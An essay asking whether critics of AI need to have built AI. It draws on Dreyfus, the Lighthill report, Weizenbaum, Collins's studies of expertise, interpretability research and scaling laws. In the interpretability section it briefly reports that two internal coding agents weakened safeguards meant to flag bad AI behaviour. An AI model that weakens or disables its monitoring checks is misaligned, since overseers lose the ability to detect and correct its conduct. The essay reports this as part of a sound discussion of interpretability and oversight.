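Armstrong and colleagues think most outsiders' predictions about AI are wrong, and that a reader in 1965 would have had good reason to find Dreyfus's implausible. They say the computer scientists of the time should still have accepted that he might be right about some things, and watched whether the cycle repeated. A commenter on Armstrong's LessWrong post about the paper objected that Dreyfus was probably in the sample only because he had been partly right. If so, his case shows that an outsider can see something insiders miss,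 but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Dreyfus also got much of his best evidence from people who built programs. His pessimistic assessment of machine translation came from Anthony Oettinger, who had produced the first mechanical dictionary for translation, and Newell had published a frank list of unsolved problems in his own programs. Papert complained that Dreyfus took difficulties researchers had reported in particular programs and declared them obstacles for all possible programs. That is a fair objection to what Dreyfus inferred, but he didn't need to write a program to learn that the existing ones had serious difficulties.

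Some builders helped Dreyfus improve his argument. When he expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972), Oettinger wrote the preface. He urged AI researchers to welcome this "critical layman", use his correct insights and clear up his misunderstandings. Dreyfus thanked Papert and other readers for correcting mistakes and suggesting improvements. He also thanked Burton Bloom, whose chess program he had described in 1965 as playing "a stupid game". He wrote that without such readers the book would have been easier to read "but also easier to dismiss".

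How well Dreyfus's criticism has held up depends on the claim. In the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) revisited the four fields where Dreyfus had seen stagnation and judged that neural networks outperformed people in game playing, translation and pattern recognition, but not in problem solving. AI systems have since proved conjectures that had defeated mathematicians for decades, so the exception for problem solving is hard to maintain.

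The language models of 2026 run on digital computers and deal fluently with words whose meaning depends on context, which refutes the limit Dreyfus set for digital machines. It counts much less against his criticism of rule-based AI, because nobody gave these models a rule for what each word means in each context. Instead, training adjusts billions of numbers until the model is good at predicting text. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's idea of a computer that would work naturally with patterns and "vague similarities", and assumed that it could not be digital. Engineers later built something rather like it by running neural networks on ordinary digital hardware.

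In 1968, Papert identified the weak step in Dreyfus's argument, the assumption that because a computer's data are exact, whatever they represent must be exact too. He pointed out that the x in an equation is a definite symbol but can stand for a number that nobody has worked out yet. Language models use exact numbers to capture meanings that can be vague and shift with the context.

Papert was less accurate about where progress would come from. He described two kinds of extremist: people like Dreyfus, and "romantic" researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from machines that were randomly connected or organised themselves. Today's models begin with random connection strengths and acquire their abilities through training, which is closer to the romantics' picture than to his. But he also expected that an intelligent system would have to be very large and that money and skilled people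 would be among the main obstacles, and those predictions have held up well.

### Lighthill's two months

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university AI research, was receiving more and more applications and wanted an opinion from outside the field. It asked Lighthill, a Cambridge professor famous for his work on fluid dynamics, to survey the field. His survey appeared with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He wrote that he was describing how AI looked to "a lay person after two months" of reading and consultation. He listed about fifty people who had helped him, including leading AI researchers.

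Lighthill divided the field into three parts. The first was advanced automation, which aimed at practical uses such as reading print or recognising speech. The second used computers to model the brain and nervous system. He thought both had achieved something, though less than their researchers had hoped. He called the third part, which lay between these two, "building robots", meaning programs and devices that imitate human abilities without being of practical use. He thought this work had failed to connect the other two, and that without it AI was hardly a single field.

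As a mathematician, he singled out researchers' failure to face up to the combinatorial explosion as one general cause of disappointment. The programs that worked did so because people had put a lot of knowledge about one narrow subject into them. A general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever", and he reported a widespread view that nobody would develop one able to learn across a large body of knowledge before the end of the century. Some scientists had written to him that machines might reach human-scale intelligence in the 1980s and surpass people by 2000.

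His survey did enormous damage to AI in Britain. Academics and funders lost confidence in the field, and nearly ten years passed before anyone tried to start another major programme there.

The most important objection was that Lighthill's scheme left out what AI researchers were mainly trying to do. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran AI research at Stanford, described this in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* as studying the structure of information and of problem solving, independently of practical uses and of how brains solve problems. He argued that chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors, so one can study looking ahead for its own sake. If that is right, Lighthill criticized the field for failing to be a bridge when most of its researchers weren't trying to build one.

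McCarthy could have made this objection without knowing how to build software. Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at the University of Sussex, made much the same objection in the volume that contained Lighthill's survey. He wrote that basic research in AI had a clear aim of its own, to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour.

Some of McCarthy's other corrections drew more on experience. Lighthill had written that a chess program's skill lies in its evaluation function, the formula that scores a position. McCarthy replied that the first chess programmers had assumed this too, but experiments had shown that choosing which moves to examine mattered more. Lighthill had also praised an automatic landing system for aircraft as a success of conventional engineering. McCarthy agreed that nobody would use AI for that, because radio signals guide the aircraft to a runway that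 is certain to be clear. AI would make more sense for a machine that had to find a dirt strip by sight and avoid the cows on it.

McCarthy mentioned that Lighthill was new to the subject and had cited no specific papers, but he spent the review on Lighthill's mistakes. He could not have accused Lighthill of not knowing mathematics, since both men were mathematicians. McCarthy had earned his degrees in mathematics at Caltech and Princeton, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007).

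Donald Michie had more to lose, because his group at Edinburgh was doing the kind of robotics that Lighthill thought least promising. He wrote a reply for the printed report, and in June 1973 he joined McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory in a televised debate with Lighthill. He could point to Freddy, an Edinburgh robot that picked parts out of a heap and assembled them into a toy car. Freddy was a real achievement and, by AI's own standards, the preferred kind of answer. But Lighthill already accepted that programs could succeed on small, carefully prepared problems, so Freddy couldn't settle his doubt that their methods would carry over to larger ones.

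Later events didn't clearly favour either side. Lighthill thought that machines were nowhere near reading handwriting, yet by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks developed by Yann LeCun and his colleagues to read cheques. But Lighthill was right that general-purpose systems would not arrive in the twentieth century. In his review, McCarthy mentioned his £250 bet that a program would beat the chess master David Levy by 1978. He lost, as did Michie and Papert, who had also bet against Levy. McCarthy also thought that master-level chess would probably have to wait until programmers could get computers to recognise general patterns on the board, but in 1983 a machine called Belle earned a master's rating mainly by searching very fast.

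McCarthy went on to criticise his own field, and one of his complaints bears on the demand for working programs. He wrote that too much AI research had the "look ma, no hands" disease. Someone would get a computer to do something new and publish a paper saying so, often without explaining how the program worked or what it showed about intelligence. A critic who met the demand in that way would have produced a program without teaching anyone anything.

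### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Weizenbaum was a computing insider. He had worked on an early computer system for banks before becoming a professor at MIT, and in 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA looked for keywords in what the user typed and used simple rules to turn the user's words into a reply, without interpreting their meaning. A complaint about one's mother, for example, might prompt a question about one's family. Weizenbaum was alarmed by how readily people confided in it, and even more alarmed when some psychiatrists suggested that programs might one day treat patients.

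Joseph Weizenbaum set out his objections in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He saw no way to put an upper limit on how intelligent a computer could become, but he thought its intelligence would always be alien to human concerns because it would not have lived a human life. He therefore argued that people should not give computers work that calls for wisdom or compassion, such as a judge's or a therapist's, even if the computers seemed able to do it. This is mostly a claim about what people ought to do, and while programming experience can show someone how a program produces its answers, it can't show whether a court should accept them.

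McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's book under the title "An Unreasonable Book" and called it "moralistic and incoherent". He was, if anything, harsher on Weizenbaum than on Lighthill. He complained that Weizenbaum suggested computers could not reason properly about human affairs but refused to name a particular task they would never be able to do. He also objected to Weizenbaum's calling some kinds of research "obscene", because he thought the term was so vague that officials could use it to stop any work they disliked.

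Both complaints were about the argument, and a philosopher could have made either. The first is fair where Weizenbaum hinted at limits on what computers can do, because nobody can test a limit he didn't specify. But it misses his main point. If it is wrong to let a machine sentence people to prison, it is wrong however well the machine does it, so Weizenbaum didn't need to find a task that computers couldn't do.

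Weizenbaum also made mistakes about technology, even though he had built ELIZA. He assumed that speech recognition machines would be so expensive that only governments and a few very large companies could afford them, and he expected governments to use them to monitor telephone calls. His fear of surveillance was reasonable, but he was badly wrong about the cost, since anyone with a cheap phone can now dictate a message.

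Weizenbaum's experience with ELIZA was most useful as evidence about people. He had watched users treat the program as if it understood them, and he knew exactly how little it contained. He could plainly program, so he met the building requirement if it asks only for that ability. Someone who wanted to save the requirement could reply that ELIZA was too simple to make him a real builder of AI, but they would then have to require more than the ability to program.

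## What programming teaches and whether it can be learned another way

Weizenbaum learned from building ELIZA how little a program needs to appear to understand, but the experience didn't help him guess the price of speech recognition. Building software evidently teaches some things that bear on AI's future and leaves out others. Defenders of the building requirement usually have one of two lessons in mind. Rodney Brooks says that people who work in AI learn how hard it is to make anything work. The LessWrong commenter who called programming "definitely necessary" thought it corrected a kind of muddled thinking that isn't specific to AI. If either is right, builders know something useful, but to exclude everyone else, defenders also have to show that people can't learn it another way.

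### Knowing how hard it is

Brooks is an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT and cofounded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In July 2017 he said that those who warn about AI don't work in it, and that people in the field "know how hard it is to get anything to work at product level", as Axios reported. In an interview that a blogger reposted as *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), he said that when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean and then the Chinese champion at Go, people concluded that such a smart machine could do just about anything.

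In EconTalk's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a podcast interview with the economist Russ Roberts, Brooks explained that we judge a person's general competence from one performance, and that this habit misleads us when we apply it to machines. If a person writes a good caption for a photograph of people playing frisbee, we can safely assume that they also know how big a frisbee is and that people don't eat frisbees, but we can't assume this about a program that writes captions.

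That is a good warning, and builders probably need it less than most people, because they have watched their own systems do something impressive and then fail at something trivial. It is also easy to pass on. Anyone who has read the frisbee example can ask what else a system can do before drawing conclusions from a demonstration. (Language models now handle both frisbee questions easily, so the example has aged, but the advice to check hasn't.)

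Brooks learned some of his lessons about difficulty by reading. He told Roberts about a news story announcing that driverless cars had arrived in Tokyo. In the details, he found that one taxi was making four round trips a day on a fixed route, with a person in the driver's seat just in case. His experience may have made him suspicious enough to look for the details, but a careful reader with no engineering background could have found them too.

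Knowing how hard it is to get a technology working is most useful for judging claims about what companies will sell in the next few years. When the 2017 interviewer pointed out that Musk was worried about what AI was going to become, Brooks asked what behaviour a regulation would change now. That is a reasonable question about regulation, but answering it wouldn't show how capable later systems will be. Every technology that works was once hard to get working, so present difficulty doesn't rule out later success. A system could also be dangerous without being good enough to sell, since a product has to work reliably, at a price customers will pay, for people who haven't read the instructions. At the MIT event, Amazon Robotics' chief technologist, Tye Brady, said that "we will always be in charge of our technology", but experience with warehouse robots can't establish that this will always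 be true.

Brooks has a stronger argument against people who put no limits on future AI. He imagines giving Isaac Newton an iPhone. Newton would see it play music, show films and display his own annotated copy of the *Principia*, and would have no idea what it couldn't do. For all he knew, it might turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks many people who argue about superintelligence are in the same position. He complains that they answer every doubt by saying that the machine will be too clever for the difficulty to matter. Someone who argues like that has stopped giving reasons. But the limit that Brooks says he and Roberts know about, and Newton wouldn't, is that the phone needs recharging. People learn that by owning a phone, and Newton would have found it out within hours.

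AI researchers know how hard AI is to build, yet they disagree about whether it is dangerous. Brooks told Roberts that none of the people who worry had ever worked in AI. In a comment on the episode, Robert Wiblin called this false, listed researchers who did worry, and cited a survey of researchers who had published at the field's two leading conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI able to outperform people would have an extremely bad result, such as human extinction, and 48% wanted society to give more priority to reducing AI's risks. The survey also gives Brooks some support. When respondents considered a well-known argument for danger by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, 63% rated the problem it describes as less valuable to work on than other problems in the field.

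Other listeners argued over whether Musk was an outsider. One said he had begun programming at ten, sold a program at twelve and written much of the software for his first company. A software developer answered that this was different from studying theoretical computer science, which she had done and he hadn't. She may well be right that his early programs taught him little about AI, but in that case the ability to program isn't the qualification that matters.

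The law professor Ryan Calo made a similar complaint in an essay on AI policy. According to The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk machines will not win* (2017), he wrote that predictions of an AI apocalypse came almost entirely from people with "no formal training in the field", naming Musk, Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His evidence was that nothing in the current literature suggested AI could fully model the intelligence of even a lower mammal. But Calo is an outsider too, and he read the research and drew conclusions about AI's prospects, which his complaint suggests outsiders can't do. His conclusion and Bostrom's both deserve an answer on their merits.

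Brooks still argues from how hard a technology is to build. In February 2026 he called the idea of humanoid robot assistants "pure fantasy thinking", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot* (2026). He has also put dates on many of his predictions, so other people can check how well he judges difficulty.

### Programming as mental discipline

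In the 2014 LessWrong thread, the commenter argued that programming teaches mental skills "you can't get any other way" because programs reveal programmers' confusions so quickly and so often.

Another commenter, jimrandomh judging by a reply, measured programmers' progress by the largest project they had designed and written alone. A project of about 100 lines, he said, tests only the mechanics of programming. At 1,000 lines a programmer has to divide a problem into parts, and at 10,000 to choose the right concepts. A project of 50,000 lines tests what he called conceptual taste and the ability to add, split and discard concepts in a large system. He meant the numbers loosely. Someone replied that a programmer who isn't ready for a 10,000-line project can easily turn it into 50,000 lines, and he agreed that repetitive code inflates the count and that some languages need five times as many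 lines as others.

The scale makes the claim more plausible but also narrower. The skills most useful for an argument about intelligence are at the upper end of the scale, and many people who can program have never designed anything that large alone. Philosophers and people who draft laws also spend much of their time choosing, splitting and discarding concepts, though they usually wait longer to discover a mistake.

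The thread's main critic found it suspicious that programmers claimed a mental skill only they could have. He asked which skills had been so rare before programming became widespread, only about thirty years earlier. He also argued that mistakes have quick consequences in plenty of other activities. He asked for a specific skill that people could learn only from programming, and suspected that the commenter had merely noticed that programmers were smarter than his other friends.

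Nobody named such a skill. The best attempt was "reductionist humility", the habit of assuming that a system contains no magic and that when it fails, the fault lies in one's own specification or model of it. The person who proposed it defended programming as the fastest and cheapest way to acquire it, though he added that many programmers don't apply it outside their work. He conceded that other engineers and research physicists probably had it too. In doing so, he gave up the second premise, because if physicists can learn the habit without writing software, a person needn't build software to have it. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, an essay by a disillusioned member of the forum, also credits successful biologists, along with physicists and computer engineers, with knowing when they have too little information to draw a conclusion.

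Computers don't expose every confusion quickly, either. A programmer who slightly misremembers what a piece of code does can misuse it for weeks before a later change makes the bug visible. Some confusions never cause a bug. Agre's programs RA and Pengi ran well enough, and he needed years to see that both represented the world as if seen from above. Running a program can show that its author is wrong about what the code will do, but the code may run perfectly even if the author's idea of intelligence is muddled.

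Psychologists have tested whether learning to program improves thinking in other areas. In the early 1980s Roy Pea and Midian Kurland found that children who had spent a year programming in the language Logo planned a set of classroom chores no better than children who hadn't. But *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (2019), by Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, combined 105 studies and found that people who learned to program did better than comparison groups by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary). The advantage was about three quarters of a standard deviation on tasks close to programming and a little under half on less similar ones, such as reasoning and mathematics. It was smaller in studies that gave the comparison group some other instruction, as we would expect if part of the benefit came from being taught something demanding.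 The learners were mostly schoolchildren and students, so the studies are weak evidence about people who have spent twenty years on large systems.

By far the best reply in the thread came from the person under attack, who doubted that AI was especially dangerous. He could program a little and had written a simple web crawler. If his doubts came from ignorance, he said, he would expect people to refute them with technical reasons he couldn't follow, but he only ever saw informal arguments. This is a useful check on anyone who claims special knowledge, because knowledge that matters to the dispute should change something in the argument.

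Programming experience sometimes does inform arguments about AI's future capabilities. In the comments under Stuart Armstrong's 2014 post *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, people argued about AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but people have written approximations that play simple games such as Pac-Man. Some commenters thought such a program was already a crude AGI that only needed to become more efficient. Another commenter, nshepperd, had implemented one and suspected that even a planet's worth of computing power wouldn't make it dangerous. Its prediction method gave priority to the latest data, so it missed connections between events far apart in time. Its planning method had to consider every possible action at least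 once, which is hopeless when there are very many.

People learn this kind of thing by building software, and it clearly improved the discussion. But nshepperd could explain it in a few sentences, and another commenter reached part of it with arithmetic that a reader who has never programmed can check. A program that writes a 1,000-character essay using 26 letters and the space has 27¹⁰⁰⁰ essays to choose from, a number with 1,432 digits. A planner that has to consider each of them will never finish.

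In the same discussion, somebody told a doubter, apparently the regular commenter XiXiDu, to take a course or review some textbooks before telling everyone they were wrong. Another participant took this as an order to "sit down, shut up, and attend to their betters". The adviser insisted that he was pointing out a gap in knowledge, not claiming higher status, and asked how he should have phrased it. He was told to leave out "I am a trained computer scientist" and say which claim was wrong and why.

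People can at least follow the advice to study without building anything, and studying may require less mathematics than beginners fear. When the owner of the web crawler said he would need several more years of probability, linear algebra and statistics before starting a machine-learning course, a commenter who had done well in such courses told him he was overestimating the requirements.

### Explaining how a zip works

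The best evidence that people overrate their own understanding comes from experiments in which nobody built anything. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this overrating the illusion of explanatory depth. They began with 16 Yale graduate students, who learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding and then rated how well they understood 48 things, mostly devices such as zips, flush toilets, cylinder locks and helicopters. The students next wrote out, step by step, how four of the devices worked, and rated their understanding of those four again. They then answered a pointed question, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to flying forwards, and gave another rating.

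The students' ratings began near the middle of the scale and had fallen by roughly a point after they answered the pointed question. They rated their new understanding higher after reading an expert's explanation, so they hadn't simply become modest about everything. The effect appeared again with 33 Yale undergraduates and with students at a less selective university. Warning people that they would have to write explanations didn't remove it. Independent readers' judgments of the written explanations agreed more closely with the lower ratings than with the original ones.

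The illusion was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge. People were fairly good at judging whether they knew the plot of a film, and their ratings for procedures such as baking biscuits hardly changed. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people can easily test themselves on a story or a recipe, but it is harder to tell when an explanation of a mechanism is complete, and people mistake a rough idea of the whole for knowledge of how the parts work. Arguments about AGI are usually about the mechanisms of a system that nobody has built yet.

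These experiments support part of the LessWrong claim. People do have vague ideas that feel clear to them, and spelling out every step exposes the vagueness. But the students did this with pen and paper. Philip Fernbach and colleagues found the same drop in self-rated understanding in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013) when they asked Americans to explain how policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions would work. They also reported that the exercise made people's political views more moderate. Later researchers replicated the drop in self-rated understanding but not the change in views. Trying to explain a carbon market therefore helped people notice gaps in their understanding, even though they could not build one to test it.

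Writing a program does have an advantage over writing an explanation. Alan Perlis, the first winner of the Turing Award, joked that you think you know something when you learn it, are surer when you can write about it, surer still when you can teach it, but certain when you can program it. An author can be pleased with a detailed explanation that is entirely wrong, but a compiler won't fill in a missing step. The pointed question about the helicopter exposed gaps in a similar way, though, and someone who knows the subject can ask that kind of question without writing a program. A historian who writes out exactly how she thinks a language model will run a company, and then lets an engineer question each step, has tested her idea severely.

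Rozenblit and Keil measured how well people thought they understood existing devices, but didn't measure whether people who had explained a device made better predictions about its successors. Explaining a device could make a person humbler and still leave them wrong about AI in 2040.

### Why nobody could copy the laser from a paper

Practice may also give people tacit knowledge, the kind that Forsythe's knowledge engineers missed. The sociologist Harry Collins described a famous example in *The TEA Set* (1974). A Canadian defence laboratory had built a new kind of carbon dioxide laser, the TEA laser, which was powerful and, for its time, cheap and simple. In the early 1970s, Collins visited several British laboratories that had wanted one and asked how they had learned to make it.

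None of the scientists had built a working laser using only published articles or other written instructions. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had one, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between laboratories. Contact with a go-between who knew all about the laser but hadn't built one wasn't enough. Some scientists failed even with an experienced builder's help.

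Some builders had part of the missing knowledge without knowing it. The wires connecting the laser's capacitors to its electrodes had to be short. Some scientists who didn't realise this still built working lasers, because they had copied an arrangement in which the wires happened to be short. Others laid out the same parts more conveniently, with longer wires, and couldn't understand why their lasers didn't work.

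Collins's go-betweens are the strongest evidence for the premise that the necessary knowledge comes only from building. They had talked to the right people and read the right papers, but they still couldn't pass on the ability to make a laser. A go-between could, however, have told you correctly that the laser existed, how powerful it was, which laboratories had one and that newcomers usually struggled for months. That would have been enough for a sensible forecast of how soon British laboratories would have more of them.

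Tacit knowledge is also of limited use in an argument. A scientist who doesn't know that the short wires matter can't use the fact to support a conclusion. Once somebody notices it, they can tell everyone, and it stops being tacit. An intermediate case is the engineer who looks at a plan and feels that it won't work but can't say why. Her feeling may be excellent evidence, but it mostly gives other people a reason to trust her, not an argument they can follow.

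### The sociologist who passed as a physicist

Collins spent more than thirty years studying the physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space caused by events such as the collision of two black holes. He visited their laboratories, went to their conferences and talked to them constantly, but he never built a detector or did their calculations. At first he could only ask questions. Eventually he could discuss their work with them, anticipate objections and sometimes take the other side in an argument.

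He and his colleague Robert Evans named this ability interactional expertise in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). People who have it can't do the work of a field, but they are fluent in its language and judgements because they have talked with its practitioners for a long time. People who can do the work have contributory expertise. Someone who has only read the literature has neither. In the 1990s Joseph Weber, who had founded the field of gravitational wave detection, published a paper claiming new evidence that he had detected the waves. Other physicists had stopped believing his claims years earlier and ignored it. A reader with no contacts in the field would have found a paper by a famous physicist in a physics journal and had no way of knowing that other physicists had dismissed his claims.

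Collins then tested himself. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven non-mathematical questions about the field, and Collins and a second physicist answered them in writing without looking anything up. One question was whether a spherical detector is equally sensitive to waves from every part of the sky. Another was whether an existing type of detector could register an imaginary kind of wave that made a ring of particles swell and shrink without changing its shape. Nine researchers in the field read both sets of answers and tried to identify the real physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins. *Nature* reported the result in July 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges".

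Nine judges are too few to rule out a modest ability to detect Collins. If each judge independently had a 20% chance of spotting him, all nine would still miss him about 13% of the time (0.8⁹). The result would be surprising, with a probability below 5%, only if each judge's chance were above about 28%. The two judges who chose Collins add little evidence, since two people tossing coins would both choose him a quarter of the time. The test also involved only one sociologist, who was unusually dedicated, and one physicist, whose answers may have been less polished than they could have been.

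Collins, Evans and colleagues reported related tests the same year in *Experiments with Interactional Expertise*, and these make the result more convincing. Colour-blind people pretended in writing to have normal colour vision, and judges with normal colour vision couldn't reliably tell. When people without perfect pitch pretended to have it, judges who had it usually caught them. Colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colours, while hardly anyone grows up hearing much about perfect pitch. So the test can detect impostors, and the people who passed seem to have done so because they had spent years immersed in talk about the subject.

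This is encouraging for someone who knows AI only through the people who build it. It suggests that a non-builder can learn to talk about a technical field well enough that its members don't notice anything missing, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that only building teaches what builders know. Suchman did something like this at Xerox. Dreyfus did less of it at first, and Papert's complaint that he misunderstood programs is roughly what one would expect about a critic who had read papers without talking enough to the researchers who worked nearby.

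Builders rely on interactional expertise too. A physicist who designs a detector's mirrors learns about the data analysis mainly by talking to the people who do it. Gary Sanders came from particle physics to manage the construction of LIGO, the observatory that later detected gravitational waves. He and Collins wrote about how managers learn to make technical decisions outside their own field. Large AI projects divide their work the same way. An engineer who keeps thousands of chips running may have no more first-hand knowledge of testing a model for dangerous abilities than a well-connected journalist does. If judging a subject required having done the work, almost nobody at an AI company could judge the company's models as a whole.

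A more serious weakness than the number of judges is that the test measured whether Collins sounded like a physicist, and only indirectly whether he was right. The questions covered only what physicists already knew, so he didn't have to predict whether the next detector would work. A current language model could very probably pass the same test. This could mean that fluent answers are poor evidence of understanding, or that people and machines can learn a great deal about a practice from its language. Either way, a critic of AI who talks like an engineer hasn't yet shown that he can forecast as well as a good engineer. The test also excluded mathematics, which matters because some arguments about AI's limits depend on proofs or on formulas fitted to data, and conversation is a slow way to learn to check those.

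Some critics think Collins underestimated practice. In *Interactional Expertise and Embodiment* (2007), an exchange with Collins, the philosopher Evan Selinger argued that people understand language partly through what they do with their bodies. Collins had pointed to Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was blind and had never really used her hands, but had become well informed and fluent because people read to her. Selinger replied that she still had a body that could move, be touched and tell front from back, which gave her more bodily experience to draw on than Collins allowed. Dreyfus, whom AI researchers had told to learn their subject properly, sided with Selinger and argued that a person can't gain practitioners' knowledge by talking to them.

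His position was consistent, because he had always held that skilled people rely on something they can't state as facts and rules. It is most persuasive for skills such as surgery or driving. Training a language model is much less physical, and its practitioners mostly read, type and argue with each other. But they also spend months watching experiments go wrong, which a visitor hears about only in summary. In *The Value of Practice* (2016), Rodrigo Ribeiro and Francisco Lima similarly argue that talk alone doesn't give people a practitioner's judgement and that being physically present where the work happens makes a difference. Collins spent a lot of time in laboratories, so his success can't show that conversation alone would have been enough.

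Anyone who wants to follow Collins's example with AI also needs practitioners who will talk. Gravitational-wave physicists let him into their meetings for decades, but companies that train the largest models keep many of their methods secret, and a critic who depends on their staff for information has a reason not to annoy them. Long conversation can also change what a critic finds worth saying. Agre worried that critics of AI had to express their disagreement in the field's own terms, and someone who has spent ten years learning to sound like an AI engineer may no longer notice which of those terms are questionable.

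## Whether people who build AI understand what they build

What a critic can learn by talking to AI engineers, or by becoming one, depends on how well the engineers understand their own systems. People tend to assume that engineers understand these systems very well because they made them. This idea goes back at least to 1710, when Giambattista Vico, a professor of rhetoric in Naples, argued that the true and the made are the same thing, so we fully know only what we have made. He thought people could be certain about geometry because they had made up its definitions, but that only God could know nature in that way, because God had made it. Vico later argued that people can know history too, because they made the laws, languages and governments it describes.

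Engineers more often quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who left the sentence "What I cannot create, I do not understand" on his blackboard when he died in 1988. Vico thought that making something gives a person knowledge of it. Feynman's claim is that a person who can't make something doesn't understand it, which leaves open whether those who can make it understand it. The building requirement relies on Feynman's claim to exclude outsiders and on Vico's to trust builders. But Feynman was a theorist, and he probably meant that he didn't trust a result until he could work it out himself from a blank page, as he did for the behaviour of electrons without having to make them.

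Vico's claim fails for many things people make. Brewers made good beer for thousands of years before nineteenth-century scientists established that living yeast turns sugar into alcohol. The brewers knew a lot about the grain, temperature and timing they controlled, but very little about what was happening in the vat.

### Sorting numbers and predicting words

Vico's claim fits ordinary software much better than it fits beer. Take a program that sorts a list of numbers. It compares the first two numbers and swaps them if the first is larger, then does the same with the second and third, and so on to the end of the list. It repeats this process until it completes a pass with no swaps. Given 3, 1, 2, it swaps 3 and 1, then 3 and 2, finds nothing to swap on the next pass, and stops at 1, 2, 3. The programmer chose every rule and knows what each is for. She can even prove that the program will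 sort any list, because each pass moves the largest remaining number to its proper place.

To build a language model, engineers choose the network's layout, which fixes the kinds of calculation it can do, and fill it with billions of random numbers called parameters. Then they run it on text. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gave 10% to the token that actually came next, its error on that token, called the loss, is −ln(0.1), or about 2.30. If it had given 20%, the loss would have been about 1.61. The computer uses calculus to work out which way to nudge each parameter to make the loss slightly smaller, then nudges them all. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts text well. The engineers chose the layout, the text, the measure of error and the size of the nudges, but they didn't write the rules the finished model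 uses to complete "The capital of France is".

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. Although Nanda's group had trained the network themselves, they had to take it apart to discover how it added. They found that it turned the numbers into waves and combined them using identities from trigonometry.

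Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, draws the same contrast between the two kinds of software in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He points out that a food delivery app lets him tip the driver because somebody programmed it to, but that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows in any detail why it chooses one word over another or why it sometimes makes a mistake. He quotes his cofounder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and calls developers' ignorance of them "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", though the brewers are a reason to doubt that it is unprecedented. Amodei was arguing for more of the kind of research his company does and hopes to profit from, but his competitors describe the technology in much the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that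 modern AI methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from a "much simpler and less interpretable process" than ordinary software design.

People who build AI mainly understand the training procedure. They know what text a model was trained on, which settings made earlier runs collapse, and how much a change to the architecture helped. Outsiders would often get these things wrong. But a model's capabilities depend on what it learns in training, and builders have to discover that by testing the model, much as everyone else does.

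### Taking a model apart

Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside trained models. Amodei's essay describes their progress as of early 2025. Most single units in a language model respond to many unrelated things, but a technique borrowed from signal processing finds combinations of units that stand for recognisable concepts, such as music that expresses discontent. Anthropic found over 30 million of these "features" in one medium-sized model. Amodei suspected that even a small model contains a billion or more, which would make 30 million at most about 3% of the total. Researchers can also strengthen a feature to see how it affects the model. When they strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge whatever the topic.

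Researchers can also trace some chains of features. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried to make models that are easier to understand from the start by training small ones in which almost all the connections had a strength of zero. They could then pick out the few connections a model used to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that had opened it. This explains how the model does that task, but it is a very long way from explaining how a large model writes a proof.

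Amodei was prepared to bet that within five to ten years researchers would have a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, but they don't have one yet. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The next month OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, which their makers presumably did not intend.

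Interpretability research also weakens the case that people must build AI to argue credibly about it. Researchers learned what they know about the insides of models by studying finished ones, and the person who studies a model needn't be the one who trained it. Amodei recommends the field to academics, especially neuroscientists, who are used to studying complicated networks they didn't make.

### A formula for average error

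Engineers can predict one thing about a model remarkably well before they train it. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's average loss from its size and the amount of data. A common form is:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the average loss per token on text the model hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict perfectly what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited data. A and B set how large these errors are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink. Researchers find the five constants by training many smaller models and fitting the formula to the results.

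In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text. For Gopher the formula gives

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

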